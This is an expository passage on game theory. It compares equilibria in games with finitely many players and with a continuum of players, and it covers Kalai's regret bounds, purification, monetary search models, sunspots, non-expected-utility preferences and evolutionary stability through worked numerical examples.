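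The realised shares vary much more than one would expect from these averages. The share on A has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.49/√n. If x is above 0.6, a driver on A could have saved 30(x − 0.6) − 10/n minutes by taking B. If it is below 0.6, a driver on B could have saved 30(0.6 − x) − 20/n minutes by taking A. The last column of the table gives the probability that at least one driver could have saved more than a minute.

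| Drivers | Probability of A | Expected journey (minutes) | Standard deviation of the share on A | Probability of regret above one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5926 | 22.67 | 0.155 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.5993 | 22.07 | 0.049 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.5999 | 22.007 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.59999 | 22.0007 | 0.005 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the average of independent draws, the probability that regret exceeds ε minutes is at most 2e^(−nε²/450).

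With a continuum of players who draw independently, the realised profile is a pure equilibrium with probability one. With n drivers, the probability of an exact pure equilibrium falls as n grows. It is 25 per cent for ten drivers, where exactly six must take A, and about 8 per cent for a hundred, where exactly sixty must. But missing the exact number matters less in a larger population, so an approximate version of the result holds in finite games.

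### Kalai's theorem on regret

Kalai (2001), in *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games*, proved that this holds for a large class of games. He calls a profile (ε, ρ) ex post Nash if, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the players draw actions from which nobody could gain more than ε by switching. The theorem covers games with finitely many actions and types, and with independent types. A player's payoff may depend on the player's own type and action and on the share of the other players with each combination of type and action, and payoff functions may differ between players. Under a continuity condition, for every ε there are constants C and B, with B below 1, such that every equilibrium of every game in the class with n or more players is (ε, CBⁿ) ex post Nash. The probability of regret therefore falls exponentially with the number of players. In the road game, the symmetric mixed equilibrium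 satisfies this bound with C = 2 and B = e^(−ε²/450).

The proof uses a set of likely outcomes, such as those in which the share on A is within 0.01 of p. Inside this set, the gain from switching from A to B varies by at most 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 minutes. The average gain over all outcomes cannot be positive, or a driver who uses A in equilibrium would prefer B. In a large population, outcomes outside the set are so rare that they hardly affect this average, so the gain cannot be much above 0.6 minutes anywhere in the set. By the law of large numbers, the set can be made smaller as n grows, and by continuity the gain then varies less within it.

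The continuity condition (uniform equicontinuity) requires that a small change in the shares has a small effect on payoffs, with the same bound for all players and all numbers of players. In his 2006 survey, Kalai shows what can go wrong without it. Each of n players chooses one of two computers and gets 1 for the better one and 0 for the other. Player 1 is an expert who knows which is better, and the others have no information. In one equilibrium, the expert chooses the better computer and everybody else tosses a coin. About half of the players then regret their choice, however large n is. The condition fails because a change in the expert's type changes the shares of the types by only 1/n but switches the payoff from each choice between 0 and 1.

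Gradwohl and Kalai define a game's strategic sensitivity as the largest effect that one player's action can have on another's payoff. In their social-isolation game, where the payoff from going out is 1 minus the proportion of others who are out, the sensitivity is 1/(n − 1). They also survey later work by Deb and Kalai, which shows that low sensitivity is enough for the ex post result even if the game is not anonymous. For example, a player's payoff may depend only on their neighbours in a social network, as long as everybody has many neighbours.

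The social-isolation game also shows why the spread of outcomes matters to a policymaker. If staying at home gives a payoff of h, each player goes out with probability 1 − h. Unlike in the road game, this probability does not depend on n, because the payoff depends only on the proportion of *other* players who are out. If a subsidy raises h from 0.4 to 0.5, the expected share of people who are out falls from 60 to 50 per cent. Among 10,000 people, the realised share is then within one percentage point of 50 about 95 per cent of the time. Gradwohl and Kalai contrast such a policy with one that has the same average but leaves either a quarter or three quarters of the population out, with equal probability.

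### Changes in the rules, and players who make mistakes

The exponential rate allowed Kalai to prove more than the absence of regret. *Large Robust Games* (Kalai, 2004) shows that the equilibria of large simultaneous-move games survive if players move in sequence, learn some of the others' choices, revise their own, make commitments or talk beforehand. The 2006 survey illustrates this with another choice between two computers. Each player privately prefers one of them, with equal probability and independently of the others. A player gets 0.1 for choosing the preferred computer, plus 0.9 times the proportion of others who make the same choice. If players move simultaneously, everybody choosing their preferred computer is an equilibrium. With two players, this breaks down if they move in sequence, because the second would rather match the first. With many players, about half will choose each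 computer whatever the early movers do, so following one's own preference remains approximately optimal.

Kalai's *Large Robust Games* (2002), an earlier draft of the article, notes a limit to this robustness. The strategies are approximately an equilibrium of the sequential game, but they are not approximately subgame perfect, because players would want to depart from them after some histories. If the first 400 of 1,000 people happened to choose the same computer, the next person would do better to join them. The theorem still holds because such histories are extremely unlikely.

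Gradwohl and Kalai also report that, in games with low strategic sensitivity, equilibrium strategies remain approximately optimal even if a fixed proportion of the other players deviate arbitrarily. If 10 of 1,000 drivers choose their road without regard to travel times, they shift x by at most 0.01, which changes the difference between the two travel times by at most 0.3 minutes. This makes the equilibrium much more credible than one that depended on every driver's behaviour.

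### When drawing gives a pure equilibrium

Kalai's theorem is the finite version of self-purification. When players in a large finite game play a mixed equilibrium, the actions they draw almost always form an approximate pure equilibrium. The theorem needs no Fubini extension, because finitely many independent draws raise no measurability problem. Khan and colleagues proved the exact result for a continuum of players and an approximate version for sequences of finite games.

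With complete information, self-purification trivially implies that an approximate pure equilibrium exists, since the draws produce one with positive probability. The implication is harder to prove when players have private types, because a pure strategy must specify an action for each type, and the same strategy has to work on average over the types of the others. In *On Purification of Equilibrium in Bayesian Games and Ex-Post Nash Equilibrium*, Cartwright and Wooders proved that it still holds: if the draws from a strategy profile are, with high probability, an approximate equilibrium of the game with known types, then some purification of the profile is an approximate equilibrium of the original game. They also showed that their bound on the approximation error cannot be improved.

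The converse fails, since a suitable pure equilibrium can exist even if players who randomize rarely reach one. Suppose 2m players form m fixed pairs, and each pair plays the X/Y game, in which both partners get 1 if they choose differently and 0 otherwise. Tossing a coin is an equilibrium with expected payoffs of ½. A pure equilibrium with the same shares also exists, in which one partner in each pair chooses X and the other Y, although everyone then earns 1 instead of ½. But the coin tosses produce this outcome in all pairs with probability only 1/2ᵐ. On average, the partners choose the same action in half of the pairs, and either of them would then gain 1 by switching alone. Adding pairs does not lower this average share, because each player's payoff still depends on one partner.

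### Do finite games have pure equilibria?

If identical players choose between two actions, A and B, an exact pure equilibrium exists for every number of players n. Suppose everybody starts on B and players move to A one at a time, as long as the next one gains by moving. When this stops, nobody on B wants to move. The last player to move gained by it, and the others on A are in the same position, so none of them wants to go back.

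With three actions, there may be no pure equilibrium for any finite n. Suppose that n players each choose rock, paper or scissors and get the average result against the others, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With a continuum of players, one third on each action is a pure equilibrium. With 30 players, ten on each action, a rock player meets nine rocks, ten papers and ten scissors, and earns 0. Switching to scissors would earn 1/29, with ten wins against paper and nine losses to rock. No other division works. If only two actions are in use, players on the losing one want to switch to the winning one. If all three are in use, adding the equilibrium conditions for the three groups gives a contradiction. The symmetric mixed equilibrium, with probability ⅓ on each action, exists for all n.

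The two readings can also differ when there are only two actions. In the game of attacking a regime, as Khan and colleagues adapted it, attacking pays 0.5 × (τ − 0.3), where τ is the share attacking, and refraining pays 0. With a continuum, there is an equilibrium in which 30 per cent attack. With 100 players, this equilibrium has an exact mixed counterpart but no exact pure one. In the mixed equilibrium, each player attacks with probability 29/99, so an attacker expects τ to be 0.3. If exactly 30 players attack, they earn 0, but a thirty-first would raise τ to 0.31 and earn 0.005, so everybody else wants to join. The only pure equilibria are those in which nobody or everybody attacks. An attacker's own weight makes joining more attractive and destabilises the 30 per cent split, whereas in the road game a driver's own weight makes switching less attractive and stabilises the pure equilibrium.

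In both examples the possible gain is of order 1/n, so the pure profiles are still approximate equilibria. Salim Rashid proved in 1983 that large games generally have approximate equilibria in pure strategies. According to Carmona's *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Large Games* (2004), Rashid's theorem requires equicontinuous payoffs, an assumption Rashid did not state. Carmona proved a more general version. If the payoff functions come from an equicontinuous family, then for every ε > 0 every sufficiently large game has a profile in which nobody can gain more than ε by deviating and at most a share ε of the players randomise. The proof replaces the finite game with a continuum game that has the same distribution of payoff functions, applies Mas-Colell's theorem, and translates the resulting equilibrium back to the finite game. Carmona also showed that Mas-Colell's theorem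 for finitely many actions follows from the result for finite games, so the two are equivalent.

The approximation is necessary even for players with two actions, if their payoffs differ. In another of Carmona's examples, half of the players want to choose the action most others choose, and the rest want to choose the other action. If n is a multiple of 4, there is no exact pure equilibrium, though in an even split nobody can gain more than 1/(n − 1) by switching. Equicontinuity is necessary too. If n players form fixed pairs and each pair plays matching pennies, one partner in each pair always wants to switch, and the gain from switching does not shrink as n grows.

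Exact pure equilibria typically do exist under stronger conditions. Carmona and Podczeck (2021), in *Strict pure strategy Nash equilibria in large finite-player games*, study games in which actions vary continuously, payoffs are smooth, and players care about the others only through finitely many summary statistics, such as the average action. They prove that for most continuum games, in a topological sense, every finite game that is close to the continuum game and has enough players has a pure equilibrium in which each player has a unique best reply. They obtained analogous results for finite action sets in a companion paper.

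They also show that each equilibrium of a continuum game is the limit of such strict pure equilibria in nearby finite games, whose payoffs may differ slightly from those of the continuum game. In the attack game with 100 players, for example, suppose 30 players get a bonus of 0.01 for attacking and the other 70 get a penalty of 0.01. If the 30 attack, each earns 0.01, while anyone else who joined would earn 0.005 − 0.01 = −0.005, so every player has a strict preference. With n players, a bonus and a penalty of 1/n work in the same way, and both vanish as n grows.

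### Using the continuum equilibrium in a finite game

Suppose that there are finitely many actions and that payoffs are continuous in the shares. Then limits of equilibria of finite games with identical players, as the number of players n grows, are equilibria of the continuum game. If symmetric mixed equilibria pₙ converge to p, any action a with positive probability in p also has positive probability in pₙ for large n, so its expected payoff in the n-player game is at least as high as that of any other action. By the law of large numbers, the realised shares are close to pₙ, and hence to p, with high probability. Continuity then implies that a is a best reply to p, so p satisfies the best-reply condition. For pure equilibria, the same argument works without the law of large numbers, because a player's switch changes the shares by only 1/n. If the continuum game has a single equilibrium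 distribution, as the road game does, the pure shares and the mixed probabilities must both converge to it.

In practice, players may want to apply the continuum equilibrium to the finite game. If each of n drivers takes road A with the continuum probability 0.6, road A takes 22 + 8/n minutes on average and road B takes 22 + 6/n. A driver could save 1.2/n minutes on average by always taking B, which is about seven seconds with ten drivers.

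Chen, Wu and Xu (2025), in *The equilibrium properties of direct strategy profiles in games with many players*, study this kind of behaviour in general. They start with a symmetric randomised equilibrium of the continuum game, in which players with the same payoff function use the same lottery. Each player in the finite game then uses the lottery for their own payoff function. This requires no coordination, and they suggest that drivers who choose at random among the routes that a traffic app recommends behave similarly. They prove that such profiles are approximate equilibria, with an error that tends to zero as n grows, and that the drawn actions form an approximate pure equilibrium with a probability that tends to one.

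Their theorems need the lottery to vary continuously with the payoff function, except on a set of size zero. This condition always holds if there are finitely many payoff functions, and so for identical players. It can fail if each player has a different payoff function. For example, let the players be the points i of [0,1], with actions 0 and 1 and payoff i + (a − τ(1))², so everybody wants to be far from the average action. In one equilibrium, players with irrational i choose 1 with probability 1 − i, and those with rational i always choose 1. The players with rational i have size zero, so the average is ½ and everybody is indifferent. But in a finite game whose players are 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, every i is rational, so every player chooses 1, and when n is large each could gain almost 1 by switching to 0.

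*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares the pure and mixed readings directly in finite games. Each of n players chooses a position, nature draws a target, and the player closest to the target wins a prize, with ties split evenly. The model covers shops competing for the nearest customers and forecasters competing to be the most accurate.

Suppose ten forecasters all know that the probability of rain is 0.7, and the forecast closest to the outcome wins. In one pure equilibrium, seven forecast rain with certainty and three forecast dry weather with certainty. Each then wins a tenth of the prize on average, since 0.7/7 = 0.3/3 = 0.1. A forecaster who switched from rain to dry would get 0.3/4 = 0.075, one who switched from dry to rain would get 0.7/8 = 0.0875, and one who reported 0.7 would never win. The share of forecasters who predict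 rain therefore equals the true probability, although no individual reports it. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each forecaster reports certain rain with a probability of about 0.71.

Once both extreme forecasts are in use, this is a congestion game, in which the players who choose an outcome share its probability. Frongillo and colleagues prove in general that the shares in pure equilibria and the probabilities in symmetric mixed equilibria converge to the same distribution, at a rate of 1/n. They assume that the set of positions that are best for some target is finite. A pure equilibrium exists if n is at least 2/p₀, where p₀ is the probability that the target belongs to the least likely of these positions, so seven forecasters are enough in the example. Some games with n just below this bound have no pure equilibrium.

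### Where the limit misleads

A game with a continuum of players can have equilibria unlike any equilibrium of the same game with finitely many players. In an example from Barlo and Carmona's *Strategic behavior in non-atomic games* (2011), each player chooses 0 or 1, and everybody's payoff is the average choice. With n players, choosing 1 instead of 0 raises the average by 1/n whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is for everybody to choose 1, however large n is. With a continuum, no single player affects the average, so everybody is indifferent and every profile is an equilibrium, including the one in which all players choose 0 and get a payoff of 0.

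In the road game, the effect of a player's own weight also shrinks like 1/n, but players weigh it against a difference in travel times that does not shrink unless the shares are right. In the game with 0 and 1, a player's own weight is the only reason to prefer one action to the other, and that reason disappears in the continuum. With a small cost of choosing 1, say 0.01, 1 is the better choice with fewer than 100 players and 0 is the better choice with more than 100. With a continuum, 0 is then the only equilibrium choice, as it is for every finite population above 100.

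The example also shows that players may do badly in an approximate equilibrium. If all n players choose 0, no player can gain more than 1/n by switching, yet they all earn 0 when they could all earn 1. Carmona and Podczeck use a similar game to explain why they wanted exact equilibria. Their limit theorem does not rule out the bad outcome in a continuum, because the nearby finite games might subtract 2/n from the payoff to choosing 1, which would make 0 each player's strict best choice when everyone else chooses 0.

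Barlo and Carmona find the same problem in a version of Nash's mass-action model. Each position in a finite game has k players, any of whom may have to play for the position, and all of them receive its payoff. For every finite k, a profile is an equilibrium exactly when the average choices at the positions form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. With a continuum at each position, no individual affects the average, so every profile is an equilibrium. In the version we used to derive Nash's theorem from Schmeidler's, each player earns the payoff of their own action, and the correspondence with Nash equilibria holds exactly.

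To remove the spurious equilibria, Barlo and Carmona let each player in the continuum believe that they alone have a small weight ε, and keep only the equilibria that are limits as ε tends to zero. In the game with 0 and 1, only choosing 1 survives. In an election with proportional representation, any pattern of votes is an equilibrium of the continuum game, but in the equilibria that survive, almost everybody votes for their favourite party, provided that not all voters have the same favourite. The equilibrium of the road game also survives, because if every driver believes that they have a weight of 1/n, the equilibrium share on A is exactly the probability p of the n-driver game, which tends to 0.6.

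Information can also disappear in the limit. Barlo and Carmona quote David Levine and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (1995), who warn that equilibria can be "radically different" with finitely many agents and with a continuum. One of their examples is a game between a government and taxpayers. With finitely many taxpayers, a government that sees only totals can still detect that somebody has deviated and respond, which makes the best possible outcome the only equilibrium. With a continuum, one person's deviation leaves the totals unchanged, so the government cannot detect it and the best outcome cannot be achieved.

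If payoffs are discontinuous, the game with a continuum of players can also lack equilibria that the finite games have. In the original regime game of Angeletos and colleagues, suppose that an attack pays ½ if at least 30 per cent of the players join it and −½ otherwise, while refraining pays 0. With a continuum of players, the only equilibria are that everybody attacks or nobody does. With 100 players, there is also a symmetric mixed equilibrium in which each player attacks with probability about 0.289. The probability that at least 29 of the other 99 players attack is then ½, so each player is indifferent between attacking and refraining. The regime falls about 44 per cent of the time. As n grows, the probability of attacking tends to 0.3, and the probability that the regime falls tends to ½.

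As the number of players n grows, the share attacking in this equilibrium becomes almost certain, but whether the regime falls does not. The standard deviation of the share shrinks like 1/√n, while the gap between the equilibrium probability and the threshold shrinks faster, like 1/n, so chance still decides whether the share ends up above or below the threshold. Regret does not vanish either. If the regime falls, those who refrained have missed a payoff of ½, and if it survives, the attackers have lost ½. The continuum has no counterpart to this equilibrium, because a share of exactly 0.3 would make the regime fall for certain.

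## When a population share and a probability are not interchangeable

Population shares and individual probabilities may not be interchangeable in a finite population, where each player has some weight, or in games like Schmeidler's, where payoffs depend on more than the overall shares. They may also not be interchangeable in a continuum of identical players who meet at random if an action changes the player's later circumstances, if the players share a source of randomness, or if they care about randomising for its own sake. Even when both interpretations give the same equilibrium, a population of players who each use a pure strategy can react differently to a disturbance than one whose players randomise.

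### Who holds the money

*A Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics* (Kiyotaki and Wright, 1993) models trade in a large population where money has no use of its own. Everyone holds either one good or one unit of money, and a share M hold money. People meet at random in pairs, and nobody wants to consume their own good. When two people with goods meet, the first wants the second's good with probability x, and in that case the second wants the first's with probability y. Barter therefore succeeds with probability xy. Someone who obtains a good they want consumes it and produces a new one. The only decision is whether to accept money for one's good.

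Suppose that everyone accepts money with probability Π. In each meeting, a person with a good gets something to consume by barter with probability (1 − M)xy. A person with money does so with probability (1 − M)xΠ, because the other person must have a good that the money holder wants and must accept money for it. Holding money is as valuable as holding a good if Π = y. The model therefore has three symmetric equilibria: everyone accepts money, nobody does, or everyone accepts it with probability y.

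The mixed equilibrium is equivalent to one in which some share of the population always accepts money and the rest never do. Kiyotaki and Wright thought this share was y, but Wright (1997), in *A Note on Purifying Mixed Strategy Equilibria in the Search Model*, showed that it is larger than y, because people who accept money are more likely to be holding it, and then they have nothing to sell.

Let a share N always accept money, with N at least M. People who never accept money spend any that they start with and get no more. In the long run, accepters hold all the money, so N − M accepters have goods. A person with money now gets something to consume with probability (N − M)x per meeting, while barter still succeeds with probability (1 − M)xy. The two are equal if

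N − M = (1 − M)y, which gives N = y + (1 − y)M.

For y = 0.4 and M = 0.5, N is 0.7. The table divides the population into three groups and adds the case Kiyotaki and Wright had in mind.

| | Everyone accepts with probability 0.4 | 70 per cent always accept | 40 per cent always accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have money | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Have a good and accept money | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Have a good and refuse money | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

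The first two columns are the same, so their payoffs are too. In the third, all the accepters hold money, and a tenth of the population consists of people who refuse money but started with some and cannot get rid of it. Nobody with a good accepts money, so it is worthless.

In the static games, a player's action had no effect on whom others would meet. Here it does, because a person's rule for accepting money affects what that person holds later. The probability of 0.4 therefore matches the share of accepters among people with goods (0.2 out of 0.5), rather than in the whole population. Shares and probabilities remain interchangeable if each person draws a permanent rule. Drawing "always accept" with probability 0.7 would then produce the pure equilibrium. The probability is 0.4 only for people who draw again at every offer.

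Wright also adds a cost of producing goods and a cost of storing money. These costs raise the probability Π at which people are indifferent, but the relation N = M + (1 − M)Π still holds.

The difference between 0.4 and 0.7 affects whether money can become established. In the published version, Wright's *A note on asymmetric and mixed strategy equilibria in the search-theoretic model* (1999), the share of accepters grows whenever accepting money is better than refusing it. Money becomes established if the initial share exceeds N, which is 0.7 here, and disappears if it is lower. If 60 per cent accept money at first, only 10 per cent of the population both accept it and have a good, which is half of what is needed, so money disappears.

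Shevchenko and Wright (2002), in *A Simple Search Model of Money with Heterogeneous Agents and Partial Acceptability*, argue that neither version of this equilibrium should be taken seriously. If some people accept money slightly more often than the equilibrium requires, everyone else wants to accept it always. The equilibrium also exists only because goods and money are indivisible, and it disappears if people can trade lotteries. Bonetto and Iacopetta (2019), in *A dynamic analysis of Nash equilibria in search models with fiat money*, cite Renero's related 1998 proof that no equilibrium path converges to a steady state in mixed strategies.

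Yet we do see partial acceptance. For example, only some shops near a border take foreign currency. Shevchenko and Wright explain this by differences between people. Each person accepts money if the share of accepters reaches a personal threshold, which depends on that person's costs, tastes and patience. With no costs the threshold is M + (1 − M)y, which is 0.7 in the example. If a fifth of the population never accepts money because of high storage costs, and the rest have no costs, then there is an equilibrium in which 80 per cent accept it. Nobody is indifferent, so a small disturbance does not change anyone's choice.

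### One coin for everybody

The equivalence also requires the players' draws to be independent. Suppose the drivers in the road game all follow a radio station that draws one road for everybody each morning, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Each driver still takes A with probability 0.6, but the share on A is now either 1 or 0. Road A takes 30 minutes when everyone uses it and road B takes 28, so the average journey is 29.2 minutes instead of the 22 minutes with independent draws. A driver who always took A would need 30 minutes on 60 per cent of mornings and 10 on the others, an average of 22. Always taking B would also average 22. Each driver would do better to ignore the radio, so following it is not an equilibrium.

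A navigation service that advises each driver separately can hide what the others are doing. Suppose it sends either 50 or 70 per cent of the drivers to A, with equal probability, and picks them at random. A driver sent to A can infer that the share is 70 per cent with probability 0.35/0.6, or 7/12. The expected share on A is then about 0.617, so the expected travel time is 22.3 minutes on A and 21.8 on B, and the driver would rather take B. A driver sent to B expects a share of 0.575 on A and would rather take A.

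Drivers will not follow any service of this kind that makes the share x random. Road A is slower when x is above 0.6, so the drivers sent to A obey only if E[x(x − 0.6)] ≤ 0, and those sent to B obey only if E[(1 − x)(x − 0.6)] ≥ 0. Let m be the average of x. The average of x² is at least m², so the first condition implies m² ≤ 0.6m, which gives m ≤ 0.6. The second implies m² − 1.6m + 0.6 ≤ 0, which gives m ≥ 0.6. So m = 0.6. The first condition then limits the average of x² to 0.36, which is m², so x cannot vary.

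In the road game, the drivers' incentives make the share certain, but players' incentives don't do this in every game. Suppose attacking a regime gives a payoff of 0.5 × (τ − 0.3), where τ is the share attacking, and refraining gives 0. Everybody watches the same fair coin and attacks only if it lands heads. No player wants to deviate after either result, because everybody attacking and nobody attacking are both equilibria. Each player attacks with probability ½, but the share attacking is always 0 or 1.

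This equilibrium has no counterpart in population shares, because an even split is not an equilibrium, whether half of the players always attack or each player tosses a separate coin. When all players follow the same coin toss, the probability of ½ describes uncertainty about what the whole population will do, not how it divides.

In economics, a sunspot is a random signal that affects behaviour but not the underlying payoffs, such as the coin in the attack game. Dávila's *Multiplicity, Instability and Sunspots in Games* (2001) studies a class of two-player games in which each player's choice responds strongly to the other's. These games have equilibria with correlated choices arbitrarily close to a pure equilibrium, and they also have at least two other pure equilibria.

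### Liking or disliking lotteries

Under expected utility, a mixture of two equally good actions is exactly as good as either of them. This follows from the independence axiom. If a person likes lottery K at least as much as lottery L, the axiom requires that, for any probability p and any third lottery M, they also like K with probability p and M otherwise at least as much as L with probability p and M otherwise.

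Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, examines equilibrium when players violate the independence axiom. Some may strictly prefer a mixture of two equally good lotteries to either one, as a consumer may prefer variety. Others strictly dislike mixtures and would pay a fee to avoid randomising.

The two cases have opposite effects on the equivalence. Suppose that identical fishers choose between a harbour job that pays £40 and a day at sea that pays £100 with probability 1 − τ and nothing otherwise, where τ is the share of fishers at sea. Each fisher values a lottery at

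V = P(£100) + 0.6 P(£40) + k P(£40)[1 − P(£40)],

where P(·) is the probability of each amount. The last term is zero for both pure actions, so the job is worth 0.6 and the sea is worth 1 − τ whatever the value of k. They are equally good if τ = 0.4. At that share, a fisher who goes to sea with probability q gets 0.6 + kq(1 − q).

| | 40 per cent always go to sea | Everyone randomises with the same probability |
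|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (expected utility) | Equilibrium | Equilibrium with probability 0.4 |
| k = −0.2 (dislikes mixtures) | Equilibrium | Never an equilibrium |
| k = 0.2 (likes mixtures) | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium with probability 3/7 |

If k = −0.2, every mixture is worse than a pure action, so only the pure reading is valid. If k = 0.2, all fishers would rather toss a coin than commit to one action, so only the mixed reading is valid. The best probability of going to sea is then (0.6 − τ)/0.4 for shares between 0.2 and 0.6, which equals τ when τ is 3/7. In this equilibrium, each fisher strictly prefers 3/7 to any other probability. If 3/7 of the fishers always went to sea instead, those at sea would get 4/7, or about 0.57, and would rather take the job.

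The evidence does not clearly show whether people like or dislike mixtures. In an experiment by Coombs and Huang that Crawford describes, subjects ranked two lotteries and a random mixture of them. Forty-five per cent of the observations conflicted with expected utility, and 59 per cent of these violations suggested a liking for mixtures. In later experiments the violations divided about equally between liking and disliking. Crawford also cites a theoretical argument by Kreps and Porteus for a dislike of mixtures. Even an expected utility maximiser will seem to dislike uncertainty if they must make another decision before it is resolved, such as whether to buy bait before knowing if they are going to sea.

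Players who like mixtures also need a way to stick to the result. A fisher who draws the harbour job gets 0.6 and would rather draw again, for an expected value of about 0.64. Crawford therefore assumes that players can commit to the outcome of their randomisation. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, go further and allow players to prefer one two-stage lottery to another with the same final probabilities, so it may matter to a player whether their own draw comes before or after the draws of others.

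A dislike of mixtures can leave a two-player game without any Nash equilibrium. Crawford's example is a version of matching pennies in which player 1 wins an amount a from player 2 if both choose their first action, a different amount b if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. This game has no pure equilibrium. If at least one player strictly dislikes mixtures, that player never randomises, so there is no mixed equilibrium either.

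Crawford therefore proposes an "equilibrium in beliefs", in which the probabilities describe what each player believes about the other. Each player's belief must be a mixture of the other's best replies, but each player may take a definite action and know what it is. If players' preferences are continuous, every game with finitely many actions has such an equilibrium. An equilibrium in beliefs is the same as a Nash equilibrium if no player dislikes mixtures.

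If we replace each player in Crawford's example with a continuum of people who all dislike mixtures, the shares of each population taking each action can equal the equilibrium beliefs about the player it replaces. Each person then takes a definite action but is uncertain what the person they meet from the other population will do.

### Returning to equilibrium after a disturbance

With expected utility and independent draws, a population whose members each play a fixed action can have the same equilibrium as one whose members all randomize, but the two need not be equally stable. Biologists have studied this difference most closely, because some animals are born with a fixed behaviour and others vary theirs.

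Suppose that members of a large population meet in random pairs, and let u(p, q) be the expected payoff of strategy p, pure or mixed, against strategy q. Maynard Smith and Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, in 1973. A strategy p* is an ESS if every other strategy p satisfies one of two conditions:

- u(p, p*) < u(p*, p*);
- u(p, p*) = u(p*, p*) and u(p, p) < u(p*, p).

The second condition matters for mixed equilibria because all the actions that p* uses do equally well against p*. A newcomer who uses only those actions therefore does as well against p* as p* itself does. The second condition requires this newcomer to do worse than p* against other newcomers.

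An ESS describes resistance to a small group of newcomers but not how a population changes over time. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, added a law of motion, now known as the replicator dynamics. If x_a is the share of the population that always takes action a, then

dx_a/dt = x_a × [u(a, x) − average payoff].

An action's share of the population grows if the action does better than average, because successful individuals have more offspring or because others copy them. Taylor and Jonker point out that a list of shares can describe a population in which each member always plays the same action or one in which every member randomizes, and that their mathematics does not distinguish the two. They use the first reading to interpret the dynamics.

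With two actions, an equilibrium that is stable under one reading is also stable under the other, but the speed of return can differ. In the X/Y game, where players do well if they choose differently, choosing each action with probability ½ is an ESS. Suppose that newcomers who always choose X make up 3 per cent of the population, and everyone else tosses a coin. The share of X is now 51.5 per cent, so the newcomers earn 0.485 and the others earn 0.5. The newcomers' share falls, but more and more slowly, because their disadvantage shrinks along with it. After 10 units of time they still make up 2.6 per cent of the population.

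If each player instead always plays X or always plays Y, and the share of X-players is again 51.5 per cent, every X-player does worse than every Y-player. The share of X-players falls from 1.5 percentage points above 50 per cent to about 0.01 points above it in the same time.

With three actions, the two populations can move in opposite directions. The following payoffs fit an example in Zeeman's *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* (1980).

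| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Action 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Action 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

If each action has a share of one third, all three actions earn ⅔. This is an equilibrium whether everybody takes each action with probability ⅓ or a different third of the population always takes each action. Now suppose newcomers who always take action 1 make up 3 per cent of the population.

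If everybody else randomises, the newcomers earn about 0.647 and the randomisers 0.607, so the newcomers' share grows. Newcomers earn 0 against each other, but a randomiser earns −4/3 against a newcomer, so the newcomers' advantage increases with their share until they replace the randomisers altogether. Equal mixing is therefore not an ESS.

If everybody else has a fixed action, the newcomers have the same initial advantage. Action 2 earns 0.557 and action 3 earns 0.617, against an average of 0.608, so type 2 declines and type 3 grows slightly. Action 1 does well against 2 and badly against 3, so this shift soon removes its advantage. The shares spiral in towards the equilibrium. Close to it, one full turn takes about 13 units of time and shrinks the disturbance to roughly 1 per cent of its size.

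The pure population recovers because the proportions of types 2 and 3 can change relative to each other. Every randomiser takes actions 2 and 3 equally often, so when randomisers become less common, both actions decline at the same rate and the population does not recover.

Taylor and Jonker had found a similar example and explained it in terms of groups. In their game, a group in which 18 out of 35 members take action 1 and 17 take action 2 can do better on average than the rest of the population. But the members who take action 2 do much better than the others, so the group's proportions change and it loses its advantage. It could keep the advantage only if the successful members shared their gains with the rest. An individual that randomises with probabilities 18/35 and 17/35 keeps the advantage without any sharing, because its offspring inherit the same probabilities.

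For random pairwise meetings, an ESS is always stable under the replicator dynamics. Taylor and Jonker proved this for nearly all games, and Zeeman removed the remaining condition. If an ESS uses all the actions, the population returns to it from any state in which every action is present. With two actions, a stable equilibrium is always an ESS, but with three it need not be. Zeeman's equilibrium attracts nearby states but is not an ESS. In the same game, if the share of action 1 is large enough, everybody ends up taking action 1, which is an ESS. These results assume continuous change. With separate generations, the population can overshoot, and Taylor and Jonker show that an ESS can then be unstable.

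In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) report a theorem by Cressman that covers populations with any finite number of types, each with its own pure or mixed strategy. A strategy is an ESS exactly when the average strategy returns to it after a small disturbance in every such population that can produce it as an average. Stability within a fixed set of types is therefore weaker than being an ESS, because it allows for fewer kinds of newcomer. In the X/Y game, the theorem ensures only that the share of X returns to one half, but the final mix of X-players, Y-players and coin-tossers depends on where the population started.

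These results assume that everyone is always available for the next meeting. Garay, Cressman and colleagues (2018), in *The ESS and replicator equation in matrix games under time constraints*, drop that assumption and find that the shares in a population of fixed types may have to differ from the probabilities in an ESS. The average strategy of the active individuals has to match the ESS. Suppose that an ESS takes action X half of the time, and that fixed X-players need so much rest that they are active only half as often as Y-players. Two thirds of the population must then be X-players for half of the active individuals to be X-players. The correction has the same form as in the money model, where the relevant share is the one among people with something to sell. Time constraints can also make an ESS dynamically unstable, as the title of a conference contribution, *Example for a dynamically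 unstable ESS and a periodic orbit*, indicates.

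## What the population reading explains, and its rivals

Under the population reading, no player has to randomise, so we don't need to explain why indifferent players would use exactly the equilibrium probabilities. We still have to explain why 60 per cent of drivers in the road game take road A when no driver cares which road they take.

### What brings the shares to equilibrium

In the road game, when the shares of drivers on the two roads are wrong, drivers on the slower road want to switch, which would help correct the shares. A single player who randomises with the wrong probabilities has no incentive to correct them, because the error changes only the opponent's payoffs.

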